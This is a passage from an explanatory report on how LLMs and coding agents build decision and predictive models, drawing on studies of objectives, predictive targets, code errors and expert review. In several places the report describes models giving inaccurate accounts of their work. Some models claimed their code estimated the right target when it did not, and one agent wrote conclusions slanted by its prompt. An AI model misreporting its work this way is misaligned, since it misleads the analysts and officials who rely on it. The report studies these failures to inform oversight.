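The Greenfields choices are typical of data analysis. In a 2024 study by Menkveld and colleagues, 164 teams of human researchers received the same financial data and reached substantially different results. Gao and Xiao repeated the exercise with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6, in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, which Ciprian summarises in a blog post. The agents all had the same data, instructions and six hypotheses, but their results also differed substantially because they made different reasonable choices about method. An analyst who runs one agent once therefore gets one of many defensible answers and may not know how widely they vary.

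*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It compared Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex with human teams that had analysed the same question. Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams. Claude Code used a considerably wider range, with nearly three times as many specifications (particular combinations of data, variables and statistical method). Yet both agents' estimates and conclusions were broadly in line with the human ones. The choice among reasonable methods may therefore make little difference on some questions, but it made a large difference on the Greenfields data, and an analyst can't tell whether it matters without trying the alternatives.

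The same work shows that a prompt can change an agent's conclusions without changing its calculations. When one prompt told Claude Code to select findings that supported the hypothesis, its estimates stayed essentially the same, but its written conclusions followed the instruction almost completely. Someone who received only the conclusion would have been misled, but could have checked it against the full set of estimates if those had been provided. This is a good reason to demand the model as well as the recommendation.

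Given the same hypothesis, data and prior belief, the two agents also adapted different parts of the analysis. Claude Code mainly changed which countries it included, while Codex changed the statistical method and the control variables. A reviewer who had learned to check Claude Code's choice of countries might therefore overlook Codex's changes to the method and controls.

The opposite problem is that agents may agree too much. When Claude had no assigned side in a check on the Greenfields task, it picked the same five options, counting the final recommendation, in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, their results can look like independent confirmation when they mostly reflect that model's preferences. Suppose two teams working alone were equally likely to pick either option on each of the four choices. They would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both teams instead had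 agents with the same preferences, and each team went along with its agent on 86% of choices, the chance of agreeing on any one choice would rise to 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%, and on all four to 33%. Real analysts working alone would not split evenly, and an agent's ordinary preferences may be less persuasive than assigned ones, so the true increase could be much smaller. Even so, a health authority that commissions two studies to be safe should ask whether both teams used the same model.

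### Following a sound argument

TecnoAndroid objects to the most alarming reading of the experiment. Both options were defensible and the agent's arguments were honest, so an analyst who found them convincing had not necessarily given up any intellectual autonomy. People often accept good arguments from colleagues and textbooks. Only 15% mentioned the agent, but people also rarely credit a colleague when they explain why they used difference-in-differences, so this finding doesn't prove that the rest were hiding something or had stopped thinking. The experiment also had no group with a human assistant who argued for one side, and a confident colleague might have had just as much influence.

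This is a fair defence of the individual analysts, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. But it is a weaker defence of the result. A coin toss decided which option the agent argued for, so most analysts who heard a good argument for weighting by production would have chosen equal weights if they had heard a good argument for those instead. Both arguments might be sound, but an analyst who heard only one could not judge which option suited the cooperative better.

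The objection is also weaker because the options at Greenfields led to different estimates and could lead to different policies, so it mattered who chose between them. The choice of weights depended on whether the board cared more about its typical member or about the total harvest. Neither the agent nor the analyst had special knowledge of that, so someone needed to ask the board.

A practical test of whether an analyst has exercised judgement, even if the agent suggested every choice, is whether they can give the best case for the option they rejected and say how it would have changed the estimate. Turner similarly holds that people who put their name on an analysis should be able to explain why the choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under alternatives. Some of the 50 might have passed this test, but that seems unlikely for the decisions where people neither took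 a position nor asked about alternatives.

### Keeping the choices open

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view before offering its own. The experiment tested neither remedy, but its results suggest that the second may protect people only a little. Among analysts who had already stated a view, the side the agent took still moved the final choice by about 54 points (the gap between switching 60% and 6% of the time), compared with 72 points overall. Analysts might be less easily swayed if they wrote down their view with reasons instead of mentioning it in passing, and this would at least leave a record if they changed their minds.

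Hearing both sides addresses the problem more directly, since the agents had influence while arguing for only one. This fits Virk and Liu's earlier finding that showing professionals two alternatives helped them find flaws on some tasks but not on others. An agent can still make one side sound better, and it may present two options when there are three, as in the stockpile example.

Analysts can't compare options unless they know there is a choice. An agent that writes "I'll weight farms by production" in the middle of a long plan has disclosed the choice, but it reads like a coding detail. Anthropic found in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. The weighting of farms could easily be mistaken for execution. Plan Mode, a feature of Claude Code, lets the user review, edit and approve the agent's whole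 plan before any work starts. Anthropic says that overall strategy is where users most want to exercise judgement. A plan that names one option per step would still anchor users to those options, so it ought to mark the steps where a competent analyst might choose differently.

Turner thinks people can get much of this from today's agents by putting standing instructions in an AGENTS.md file, which the agent reads before it starts work. Under these instructions, the agent would make each choice explicit and explain why the analyst might choose differently. Aporia, a research tool for programmers, goes further by keeping a "decision bank", a list of the choices behind a program. Its developers tested it with 14 programmers, so it is promising but not yet established, and it may not work as well for policy analysis. Programmers can often test whether code carries out a decision, such as weighting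 farms by production, but a test can't show whether the board would want that weighting.

A list of choices also lets an agent try the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the Greenfields analysis, and an agent could run them all. If 15 of the 16 estimates were above 4%, the board could stop worrying about most of the choices. If eight were above 4% and eight below 3%, the board would need to know which choice separated them. This is sensitivity analysis applied to structural assumptions. Someone must still decide which versions answer the board's question, because counting them doesn't settle that.

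The effect of different starting beliefs can be tested in much the same way. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave each agent a short description of a persona, such as a sceptic, that stated a scientific belief, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. It ran 20 agents per persona on each question. An authority could copy this on a smaller scale by giving one agent a prompt from a supporter of the stockpile and another a prompt from an opponent, then comparing the models they build. The same project used a different company's model to screen the analyses for major errors, and had people with PhD-level statistical training rate a sample to check the screening. Such a screen helps find mistakes, but it would pass both ways of weighting the farms.

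The research institute Data & Society (2026) reaches a related conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It distinguishes auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the agent as it works, and steering it beforehand by setting its task and constraints. All three are necessary, and each has limits. For modelling choices, steering is probably the most valuable, because auditors looking for failures will find nothing wrong with a defensible choice.

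AI developers' own rules for their models address part of the problem. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. The Greenfields experiment can't show how well Claude follows such rules by default, because the researchers instructed it to take sides. The rules also don't clearly cover a model that proposes the same weighting in nearly every run. Such a model has no agenda in the ordinary sense, and it may not treat the choice of weights as a matter that calls for balance.

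People should settle some of the choices before giving the agent the task. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) includes a medical task about whether an exposure causes disease. The original prompt contains no strong indication of the right analysis. A second version adds an instruction to estimate the total effect of the exposure, and a third also includes the timing of follow-up visits and medication use, which were measured after the exposure. Both additions matter because an exposure might cause disease partly by changing what medication people take. An analysis that holds medication constant would then leave out part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Greenfields' board could have removed a similar ambiguity in one sentence by saying whether it wanted more crops per hectare or more crops per dollar its members spent.

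## What AI systems get right and wrong when they build decision models

An instruction like that settles one choice, but an LLM that builds a decision model makes many others. It may have to work out what the decision-maker wants, what to predict, which parts the model needs, where to get the numbers and how to turn it all into code. LLMs do well when someone has already specified these things, and the newest do very well. They are much less reliable when the request omits something a specialist would supply without being asked.

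### Objectives

A decision analyst usually begins by asking what the decision-maker wants to achieve. Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested whether an LLM could list these objectives. They chose six published decision analyses in which experienced analysts had carefully worked out the objectives, on subjects such as evacuating large buildings, cybersecurity and early-stage drug development. They then asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives in the same settings, once with a simple prompt and once with detailed guidance, and scored the 12 lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties. At least one author from each original paper reviewed the scores.

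Most of the objectives were good individually, with median scores of 5 for being measurable and 6.25 for being understandable. The lists as a whole were poor, with median scores of 2.75 for completeness, 3 for avoiding redundancy and 2 for conciseness. Eleven of the 12 lists had 20 objectives, yet neither of the two lists for evacuating buildings included the risk to rescuers or the effect on people's friends and relatives.

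Much of the trouble came from means objectives, which matter only because they help to achieve something else. Suppose the health authority scores the stockpile 8 out of 10 for preventing deaths and 4 for cost, and scores the reserve contract 6 and 9. With equal weights, the contract wins by 15 to 12. Now suppose an LLM adds fast delivery as an objective, on which the stockpile scores 10 and the contract 4. The stockpile then wins by 22 to 19. But fast delivery matters only because it prevents deaths, and the score for deaths already reflected that, so adding it counts the same benefit twice.

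The detailed prompt defined all nine properties and told GPT-4o Mini to leave out means objectives. It raised only 15 of the 54 scores, ten of them by half a point, and lowered six. Simon and Siebert got better results in two of the settings by giving the LLM both methods for thinking up objectives, such as imagining an ideal option, and an expert's criticism of its first attempt. The lists shrank to six objectives, and the score for avoiding redundancy rose from 2 to 5 for cybersecurity and from 2.5 to 5 for drug development. Completeness rose by a point in one setting and fell by half a point in the other. An official without training could copy the methods but couldn't write the criticism.

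Simon calls human decision analysts essential in INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, a press release about the research. The evidence for that comes from GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, which gave broadly similar results but are all well behind today's LLMs. A current LLM would probably follow the instruction about means objectives more often. It may not produce much more complete lists, because it has no information about what a particular authority cares about if nobody has written it down. GPT-4o Mini came closest to a complete list for defence energy, where the published objectives came from public documents that may have been in its training data.

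A list that is inadequate for an analyst can still help an official. Ralph Keeney, who wrote the evacuation paper, thought both of the LLM's lists were "better than most individuals could create" but unfit for a quality decision analysis. Simon and Siebert suggest that people write their own list before seeing the LLM's list, so that it doesn't anchor them, and then merge the two.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) asked ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 how to compare electric cars costing up to €35,000 in Slovenia. Within about a minute, each produced a structured list of criteria, such as range, charging speed and resale value. Bohanec and colleagues think this could save days or even weeks of work, but this is their judgement as decision analysts, and they did not measure it.

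The researchers were warier about letting an LLM decide how the criteria trade off against each other. The LLMs wrote sensible rules for combining, say, a car's price and registration fee into an overall purchase cost. But the rules reflected preferences pooled from the training data, which a buyer may not share. The buyer could ask for changes, such as more weight on range, but only after checking the rules closely enough to notice where they disagreed.

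### The target of a predictive model

A predictive risk model can fail because of its target, the quantity it estimates. In the earlier child-welfare example, decision dependency made a model understate the risk to children whom the agency screened out. Decision dependency can also make a model rank children's risk in the wrong order.

Suppose an agency has records of 50 high-risk cases and 50 low-risk ones. It investigated 40 of the high-risk cases, and 10% of those children returned. Of the 10 it did not investigate, 50% returned. The recorded return rate for high-risk cases is therefore 18% (4 + 5 = 9 of 50 children). The agency investigated none of the low-risk cases, and 20% of those children returned. A model trained on these records therefore predicts that low-risk children are more likely to return than high-risk ones. An agency that followed the model would stop investigating the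 children its investigations had helped most.

With X again standing for a child's recorded characteristics, Y for the recorded outcome and T = 1 for an investigation, the recorded rate is a mixture:

E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 1] + P(T = 0 | X) × E[Y | X, T = 0].

For the high-risk children, this is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome without an investigation. Zhang and Coston derive it in two steps:

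E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The first step assumes, as before, that caseworkers did not act on anything relevant outside the records, so the children they did not investigate can represent the rest. The second step holds because the recorded outcome for a child nobody investigated is the outcome without an investigation. The answer for the high-risk children is 50%.

If the investigated children are representative too, subtracting the recorded rate from the needed one gives the size of the mistake:

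E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = P(T = 1 | X) × (E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X]),

where Y(1) is the outcome with an investigation. For the high-risk children, this is 0.8 × (50% − 10%) = 32 percentage points, and for the low-risk children it is zero. The error is largest where the agency intervened most often and did the most good.

An LLM can fix this in its code in three ways. It can train the model only on cases the agency did not investigate. It can train on all cases, with investigation as a predictor, and then set that predictor to "no" when making predictions. Or it can weight each uninvestigated case by one divided by its probability of not being investigated, so that each of the 10 high-risk children counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5 children. All three can recover the 50%. A common method that looks similar keeps the investigated cases and reweights them too. It would give 30%, halfway between 10% and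 50%, which puts the groups in the right order but still understates the risk.

The correct estimate also uses far less data. Five returns among 10 children give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81%, so a real agency would need many more uninvestigated cases before relying on the figure.

### How often LLMs choose the right target

Zhang and Coston asked 11 LLMs to write code for this kind of model. They collected responses from six in August 2026: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. In late September they added five newer ones: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each LLM answered seven versions of the prompt 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them on child welfare, for a total of 9,240 responses. Another LLM scored the code. It agreed with an author about whether the code aimed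 at the right target on 104 of 105 responses from the newer models.

The basic child-welfare request was for a model to predict which children would return, to "inform future screening decisions". According to its description of the data, investigated families received services such as counselling and home visits over the next six months, so the LLM had the facts it needed to notice the problem. The healthcare request was about patients' future costs without extra care management, and the employment request was about people's earnings without job training.

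| Prompt | LLMs | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | August | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Basic request | September | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | August | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes | September | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Instruction to train only on cases without intervention | August | 99% | 100% | 100% |
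| Instruction to train only on cases without intervention | September | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer LLMs did better on average with the basic request, but they varied widely. In child welfare, Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 responses and Fable 5.1 in 7, while GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 never did. The second child-welfare dataset gave similar results. In employment, GPT-6 Astra chose the right target in only 3 of 30 responses, compared with 29 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so an agency can't assume that upgrading to a newer LLM will give it the right target.

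The 78% in employment may also overstate the newer LLMs' ability. The data come from a job-training trial that causal inference researchers have studied for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the LLMs were trained on some of that work. The pair disguised the data, and the newer models named the source or a related study in only 17 of their 1,050 employment responses, but an LLM can recognise a problem without naming its source.

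Recognizing the original research didn't help the models in healthcare. About a quarter of the newer models' healthcare responses named that research or something related to it, but the research is famous for a different flaw, the use of a patient's cost as a measure of how much care they need. In the system it examined, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Fixing the decision dependency would not fix the flawed use of cost.

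These percentages measure how often the target was wrong, rather than how often decisions would be wrong, because Zhang and Coston judged the code without running it. The harm from a wrong target follows the formula above. Only 0.9% of the patients in the healthcare data had joined the care programme. If joining cut a patient's cost by $5,000, a model trained on everyone would understate the average cost by only about $45, though the error could be much larger for the sickest patients if many of them had joined. In the child-welfare data, which the researchers generated themselves, the agency investigated about half the children and lowered their risk by an average of 20 points, so the average error would be about 10 points. In the real agency's records, the estimated effect of investigating was half as large.

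The plain description raised the newer LLMs' score to 448 correct responses out of 450. It mentioned that the agency may offer services to families it investigates, and that outcomes may differ as a result. It also stated that the LLM could use the screening decision in training but that the finished model should not take it as an input. The newer LLMs can clearly apply the remedy when given this information. But an analyst has to find the problem before writing that description, and an official who hasn't found it would send something closer to the basic request.

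The August models' average of 51% in child welfare combines very high and very low scores. With the plain description, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 were right in at least 29 of 30 responses, while Sonnet 4.6 was right in two, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano in none. The September group had no Haiku or nano model, so part of its advantage may come from model size. But Sonnet 5.5 was right in all 30 responses, so at least one September model did better than its August counterpart.

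### Naming the problem without fixing it

When given the basic request, newer LLMs often described the decision dependency in their text but wrote code that ignored it. They did so in 57% of child-welfare responses, 40% of healthcare responses and 14% of employment responses. GPT-6 Astra mentioned the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none. These figures are somewhat less reliable than those for the code, because the scoring LLM and the author agreed less often on whether a response mentioned the problem (95 of 105 responses).

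In 109 of these 167 responses, the LLM warned explicitly that its model did not estimate outcomes without intervention. An analyst who reads this warning can ask for a different model, and the results above suggest that adding one sentence to the prompt would usually be enough to get one. But a caseworker who receives only the risk scores would not see the warning. Analysts may also fail to act on it, since most analysts in the Greenfields experiment accepted their agent's choice of what to measure.

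AI systems now rarely make false claims about what their code does. When the August models received one of three plain descriptions of the setting, they claimed to estimate the right target with code that did not, or misdescribed what the code did, in 8.1% of their responses. In one child-welfare response, the AI system said it would rank cases by their risk if no one investigated, but it had trained the decision model on investigated and uninvestigated cases alike. The September models made such false claims in two of 1,350 responses (0.15%) to the same prompts.

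People first have to decide whether to build such a model at all. GPT-5.6 Sol declined to rank individual children in 43 responses and GPT-5 in one, citing possible harm to families. None of the September models declined. Zhang and Coston advise people to take such objections seriously but not to count on an LLM to raise them.

### Structure

Once the objectives or target are clear, the LLM has to decide which parts the model needs and how they connect. *LAMDA* introduced a new set of typical decision problems under risk to test its workflow for drawing influence diagrams. The workflow was effective at identifying the key factors and relationships in the text, and its diagrams led to better decisions than chain-of-thought prompting, which asks an LLM to reason step by step before answering. This is good evidence for having an LLM draw the diagram before it recommends anything. But matching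 a decision analyst would be harder than beating an LLM without a diagram, and a test that starts from a written problem can't show what happens when the writer has forgotten an option.

Bohanec and colleagues also had good results with the structure of the criteria. ChatGPT arranged its criteria for electric cars in a tree, in which purchase cost and running cost combine into economy, economy combines with other branches into the cost of ownership, and so on up to the car's overall suitability. They compared the tree's quality to that of the best university students' work. DeepSeek's tree was somewhat worse, and DeepSeek needed an extra instruction to keep the branches narrow.

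ChatGPT's tree has 20 points at which criteria combine, and each needs its own table of rules. Bohanec and colleagues found that the LLMs couldn't keep track of so many tables, and that the contents could change unpredictably during a conversation. Individual tables can also have gaps. ChatGPT's tree has five price bands, but its table for purchase cost covers only four and leaves out cars above €35,000. Bohanec and colleagues describe this table as complete. The omission doesn't affect a buyer with a limit of €35,000, but it shows how easily experts can miss a gap in a tidy table. Bohanec and colleagues recommend starting the model with an LLM and then moving it to specialised software, which keeps the rules fixed. Agents that save their work in files may have less trouble than the chatbots of mid-2025.

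Optimisation models can be tested more strictly because each problem has a best value that a program can check. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, gave 2,634 written problems from nine benchmarks to 11 versions of Qwen, a family of open LLMs. The largest had 27 billion parameters. Each LLM had to identify the variables, objective and constraints, then write a program that solved the problem.

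The best average accuracy across the nine benchmarks was 73%. The mid-sized Qwen3.5-9B scored 46% when it wrote a program once and could not revise it, and 65% when it could run the program, see the result and try again. It reached 68% when it also kept a written list of the decision model's variables, constraints and other parts, which it could edit as it worked. The list raised the smaller Qwen3.5-4B's score from 37% to 56% but did not help Qwen3-8B.

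Some of the improvement from running the code probably has little to do with understanding the problem. Qwen3-14B scored 18% on its first attempt and 67% when it could revise, yet the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 58% on its first attempt. The larger model seems to have failed at something more basic, such as producing a program that ran.

Accuracy also varied widely with difficulty. With the editable list, Qwen3.5-9B solved 87% of the problems in an easy benchmark, 47% in IndustryOR and 34% in OptMATH. None of the 11 LLMs is close to the frontier, so these figures underestimate what the best current systems can do. It is unclear by how much, because accuracy rose by only about six points as model size increased from 9 to 27 billion parameters.

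An LLM that scored perfectly on a benchmark would still leave the stockpile problem unsolved. If the benchmark described the two options and asked for the lowest expected cost, an LLM would pass by answering 52 million.

### Inputs

Health economists have tested whether LLMs can rebuild published cost-effectiveness models, and the results depend heavily on how much information the LLM is given. In *Artificial Intelligence to Automate Health Economic Modelling*, Reason, Rawlinson and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the full methods, assumptions and numbers for two cancer models and had it write the code for each model 15 times. For lung cancer, 14 of the 15 versions had no errors. For kidney cancer, nine had no errors and four had a single minor error. The error-free versions came within 1% of the published cost-effectiveness results.

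That was impressive for GPT-4, but the conditions were close to ideal. Reason and colleagues had complete information on both models, and two of them worked for Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes a drug that both models assess. They refined their prompts on the same two models until they could improve them no further, so GPT-4 would probably have done worse on a new model. They split the lung-cancer model into 33 prompts because GPT-4 could handle only about 4,000 words at once, and they simplified one kidney-cancer calculation by hand. Current LLMs can read far longer texts, which removes most of the need to split the work.

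They also asked only for the main result and left out the sensitivity analyses. An official would want those most, since they show how wrong an input could be before the preferred treatment changes.

LLMs do worse when they have to find the inputs themselves, as Samur and colleagues found when their GPT-4 platform had only a published article to work from. In the newer test by Hawkins and colleagues, the code ran at once, but the article lacked three of the inputs. Writing the code is no longer the main obstacle. When an article omits an input, even a better LLM has to ask for it, look elsewhere or estimate it, and a responsible user would want the LLM to say which it did.

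When Bohanec and colleagues had the LLMs collect data on electric cars from websites, the figures were often old even though newer ones were available. Asking explicitly for recent data helped. An outdated price looks the same in a table as a current one, and in a cost-effectiveness model it could change which drug appears worth buying.

### Code

Even with a good plan, an AI system may write code that doesn't follow it. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the records of 7,802 eyes treated for an age-related disease of the retina. An earlier team had published a study of these records along with its code, so the researchers could compare the agent's work with that study. They ran the agent nine times in each of three modes, which gave it different amounts of independence. In the first, it only proposed research questions.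 In the second, it received the aims, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. In the third, the researchers supplied a detailed plan.

The agent did well in the early stages. Two researchers rated its 18 questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance, but only 3.0 for novelty. The agent chose the right kind of analysis in all nine of its own plans. It also got simple results right. For example, in every completed run, the median time for an eye to reach good vision was about two years.

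That agreement hid a mistake. In all six runs in the two less independent modes, the agent left 184 eyes out of this analysis because it used a strict inequality for a cut-off, much like writing "below 70" instead of "70 or below". The mistake didn't cause a crash and hardly changed the median. Claude could give the correct number of eyes, 5,978, when the researchers asked about the published study in separate sessions, but in these runs the agent reported 5,794 and carried on. An analyst who repeated the analysis in the same mode as a check would have seen the same wrong number each time.

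The quality of a plan was also a poor guide to the quality of the code. The two best plans led to the worst results. One specified how to handle patients' initial vision, but the code handled it differently and crashed. The other excluded the number of injections from the main model, but the code included it. With injections included, each five extra letters that a patient could read at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by 33%, compared with 43% in the published analysis. The vaguest plan led to the most accurate selection of patients. Nine plans are too few to show that good plans don't help, but an expert who approved the plans without checking the code would have missed these errors.

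Detailed instructions from the researchers fixed some problems but not others. Seven of the eight completed runs now had the right number of eyes. But the agent repeatedly included the number of injections in the main model, even though the plan said to leave it out and explained why. In half of the completed runs, the estimate for initial vision was more than 10% too low. GPT-4o Mini had similar trouble when Simon and Siebert told it to leave out means objectives. LLMs may follow instructions to include something more reliably than instructions to omit it, so a reviewer should check for things that were supposed to be left out.

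One error made the model look better. In a run that used Python rather than R, the code split the patients' records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. This raised the model's concordance, which measures how often it puts two patients in the right order, from 0.75 to 0.87. The run also reversed one of the main findings. The agent reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time, called this paradoxical, and still interpreted it confidently.

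Claude Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model. Sonnet 5.5 followed the plain descriptions of Zhang and Coston far better than Sonnet 4.6 did, so it would probably make fewer of these mistakes too. It is harder to guess whether Sonnet 5.5 would make fewer silent errors, because nothing warns an agent that they need fixing.

### Stated assumptions

A model with the right target and correct code can still mislead people who don't know its assumptions. In the child-welfare example, the 50% is right only if the 10 high-risk children whom the agency left alone were like the 40 it investigated. If caseworkers left the 10 alone because a capable grandmother had moved in, and the records don't mention her, the true risk for the 40 investigated children could be much higher. People need to know about the assumption before they can ask the caseworkers whether it holds.

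LLMs seldom mention the assumptions behind a method when they are only told which method to use. Zhang and Coston told the LLMs to train only on cases without intervention, and nearly all of the code did so. Of the correct responses, 2.4% from the August models named any assumption the method needs, compared with 21% from the September models. The test was lenient, because a response passed if it named one assumption, even if the method needed several, and it didn't have to discuss whether the assumption was plausible. Opus 5.5 produced more than half of the September models' passes in child welfare.

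The newer LLMs named assumptions much more often when they were given less instruction. When they received only the plain description and had to choose a method themselves, about 72% of the responses that the test covered named an assumption. An LLM that has to work out the method may be more likely to explain what justifies it, while one that is told which method to use may leave the justification to the user. An analyst who already knows which method to use therefore has a reason to ask for the method's assumptions too.

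Similarly, none of the agent's original runs on the eye records tested whether the main statistical method's assumption held, and only one mentioned it. The method assumes that a factor, such as a patient's initial vision, has the same proportional effect on the outcome rate throughout the study, which was not true of several important factors. When the researchers asked for such checks, the agent carried them out in 17 of 18 runs. The published analysis had the same fault and also didn't account for similarities within the same patient's data. Matching the human experts therefore didn't prove that the agent's model was right.

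Asking an LLM how confident it is a poor substitute for asking what it assumed. In a follow-up with the August models, Zhang and Coston asked the LLM twice about the same code. They asked how confident it was that its choice of training cases avoided distortion from past decisions, once as a percentage and once in categories from "very confident" to "not at all confident". Both times, the LLM could also answer that the code made no attempt to avoid the distortion. In 331 of 1,260 cases, it gave that answer when asked for a percentage but chose a level of confidence when offered categories.

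When the prompt supplied the assumption along with the target and the method, all 450 responses from the September models named an assumption. The models only had to repeat what they had read, so this result is less reassuring than it sounds. They could not find out whether the agency's caseworkers had known about the grandmother.

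## When an expert modeller should stay in the loop

A modeller could have found out about the grandmother by asking the caseworkers how they decide which families to leave alone. But expert modellers' time is expensive, and LLMs now let many more people build decision models. Organisations therefore have to decide which models an expert should review, and when.

### How much review to demand

The strictest view is that an expert should review every consequential model, because even specialists make plenty of mistakes and an official working with an LLM could easily do worse. *Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) covers all 41 appraisals of single medicines completed in 2017 by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the English body that assesses treatments. The drug companies' models had all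 gone through some kind of validation, but 39 had at least one reported technical error and 20 had five or more.

Supporters of this view add that it is hard to know which models are safe to leave without expert review, because anyone who judges the risk by looking at the model is relying on a model that may be wrong. Because the two-option stockpile model leaves out the reserve contract, it looks like a simple comparison that hardly needs an expert.

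A second view is that review should increase with the stakes and with the model's influence on the decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose such a scheme for AI systems in general. When the risk is low, the system works independently while people monitor it and step in if something looks wrong. When the risk is medium or high, a person checks and corrects its output as it works. In the most sensitive settings, people keep ultimate authority over the system, including its objectives. Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that review causes delay, which can do harm in an emergency.

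A model's influence on the decision matters as much as the sum of money involved. A model of a 40 million purchase needs less scrutiny if officials use it to start a discussion than if they buy whatever it recommends. The best argument for grading scrutiny is that experts have limited time, and reviewing a trivial model for a week leaves them less time for an important one. Participants in workshops described in NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025) warned of a shortage of trained peer reviewers in health economics and were unsure where to set the threshold for human oversight.

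The third view is that automated checks and people who know the subject can replace most modelling review as AI improves. Its supporters can point out that human reviewers miss many errors. Panko, in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 students search a spreadsheet for eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of them. Groups of three found 83%, but only by pooling what their members had already found. If three reviewers missed errors independently, they would together catch 1 − 0.37³, or about 95%, so these students probably overlooked many of the same ones. Adding more reviewers of the same kind may therefore help less than an organisation expects.

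Automated checks are also quick enough to repeat after every change, and models may soon outnumber reviewers. In *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models*, Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues report building a cancer cost-effectiveness model in 68.5 hours with help from ChatGPT and Claude, compared with an estimated 160 hours for conventional work. This was one model at one company, and the estimate reflects a typical timeline rather than a second team's work. They leave accuracy and the need for quality assurance to future research, so checking might take up some of the 91.5 hours saved.

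### What modellers do before and after the mathematics

How much an organisation loses by dropping the modeller depends on what modellers do, much of which is hard to see from outside. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 people who build optimisation models for uses such as healthcare, logistics and defence. These modellers worked in six stages, often returning to earlier ones: working out the problem, processing the data, developing the model, coding it, validating it and putting it into use. An LLM that turns a written problem into a program mostly does the developing and coding.

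Clients' first descriptions are often vague or contradictory, and the relevant knowledge is spread among managers, engineers and the people who will use the result. The modeller has to reconcile what they say. One consultant asks early on how the client will measure whether the project has delivered value, and sometimes concludes that the client should change a business process and doesn't need an optimisation model. An LLM asked for a model will probably build one without checking whether the client needs it.

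Two interviewees estimated that they spent 70% of their time cleaning data. This work can change the problem being modelled as well as the inputs. For example, if nobody has recorded the probabilities a model needs, the modeller must simplify the model or ask people who know the field to estimate them.

Constraints often emerge only after the modeller has a solution to show. An experienced transport analyst said that "99% of the time" the customer found something missing from the model, and that the usual reply was "well, you didn't tell me that". Practitioners therefore show people a concrete result, such as a sample course timetable, and ask whether it would work. Similarly, a procurement officer might first think to mention reserve contracts, the option missing from the stockpile example, on hearing that the authority is about to spend 40 million on doses it may not need.

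Modellers also test their own work informally. One runs the model without constraints, then adds them one at a time and checks whether the solution changes as expected. Another writes a program to flag data that violate the model's assumptions. Little of this work is visible in the finished model, where a single line of algebra may have taken three meetings to get right.

These interviews are good evidence that modellers do this work and consider it essential. They don't show how many bad decisions it prevents, because Lawless and colleagues did not compare projects with and without a modeller. Six of the 15 interviewees were PhD students, although all had worked on at least one real project. Health modellers gave similar answers, according to a summary from INAHTA, a network of agencies that assess health technologies. When asked about avoiding errors, they talked mainly about defining the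 decision question and working out the concepts behind the model.

An expert's contribution can be quite short. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Planning of Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and Wang (2025) had GPT-4o draft a model of where to build charging points in the Chinese city of Chengdu. An expert pointed out that traffic is not the same as demand for charging, since most passing cars don't need to charge, and GPT-4o added a factor for the share that do. The expert also noticed that cars in the model moved between locations instantly, and GPT-4o added a travel time.

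Every driver knows that it takes time to cross a city, but noticing that a model leaves out travel time requires reading its constraints and thinking about what they mean. Zheng and colleagues were experts in both optimisation and energy, so we can't tell from their case which kind of expertise was needed.

An LLM might eventually ask some of the modeller's questions too. Lawless and colleagues suggest that one could turn a client's vague goal into several concrete versions to choose from. It could also ask the health authority, before modelling anything, how else it might obtain vaccine. If an LLM reliably asked fairly obvious questions like this one, the case for doing without a modeller would be much stronger. To test this fairly, researchers could take real decisions, remove a known option from each, and count how often the LLM's questions led officials to mention it.

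### What automated checks can catch

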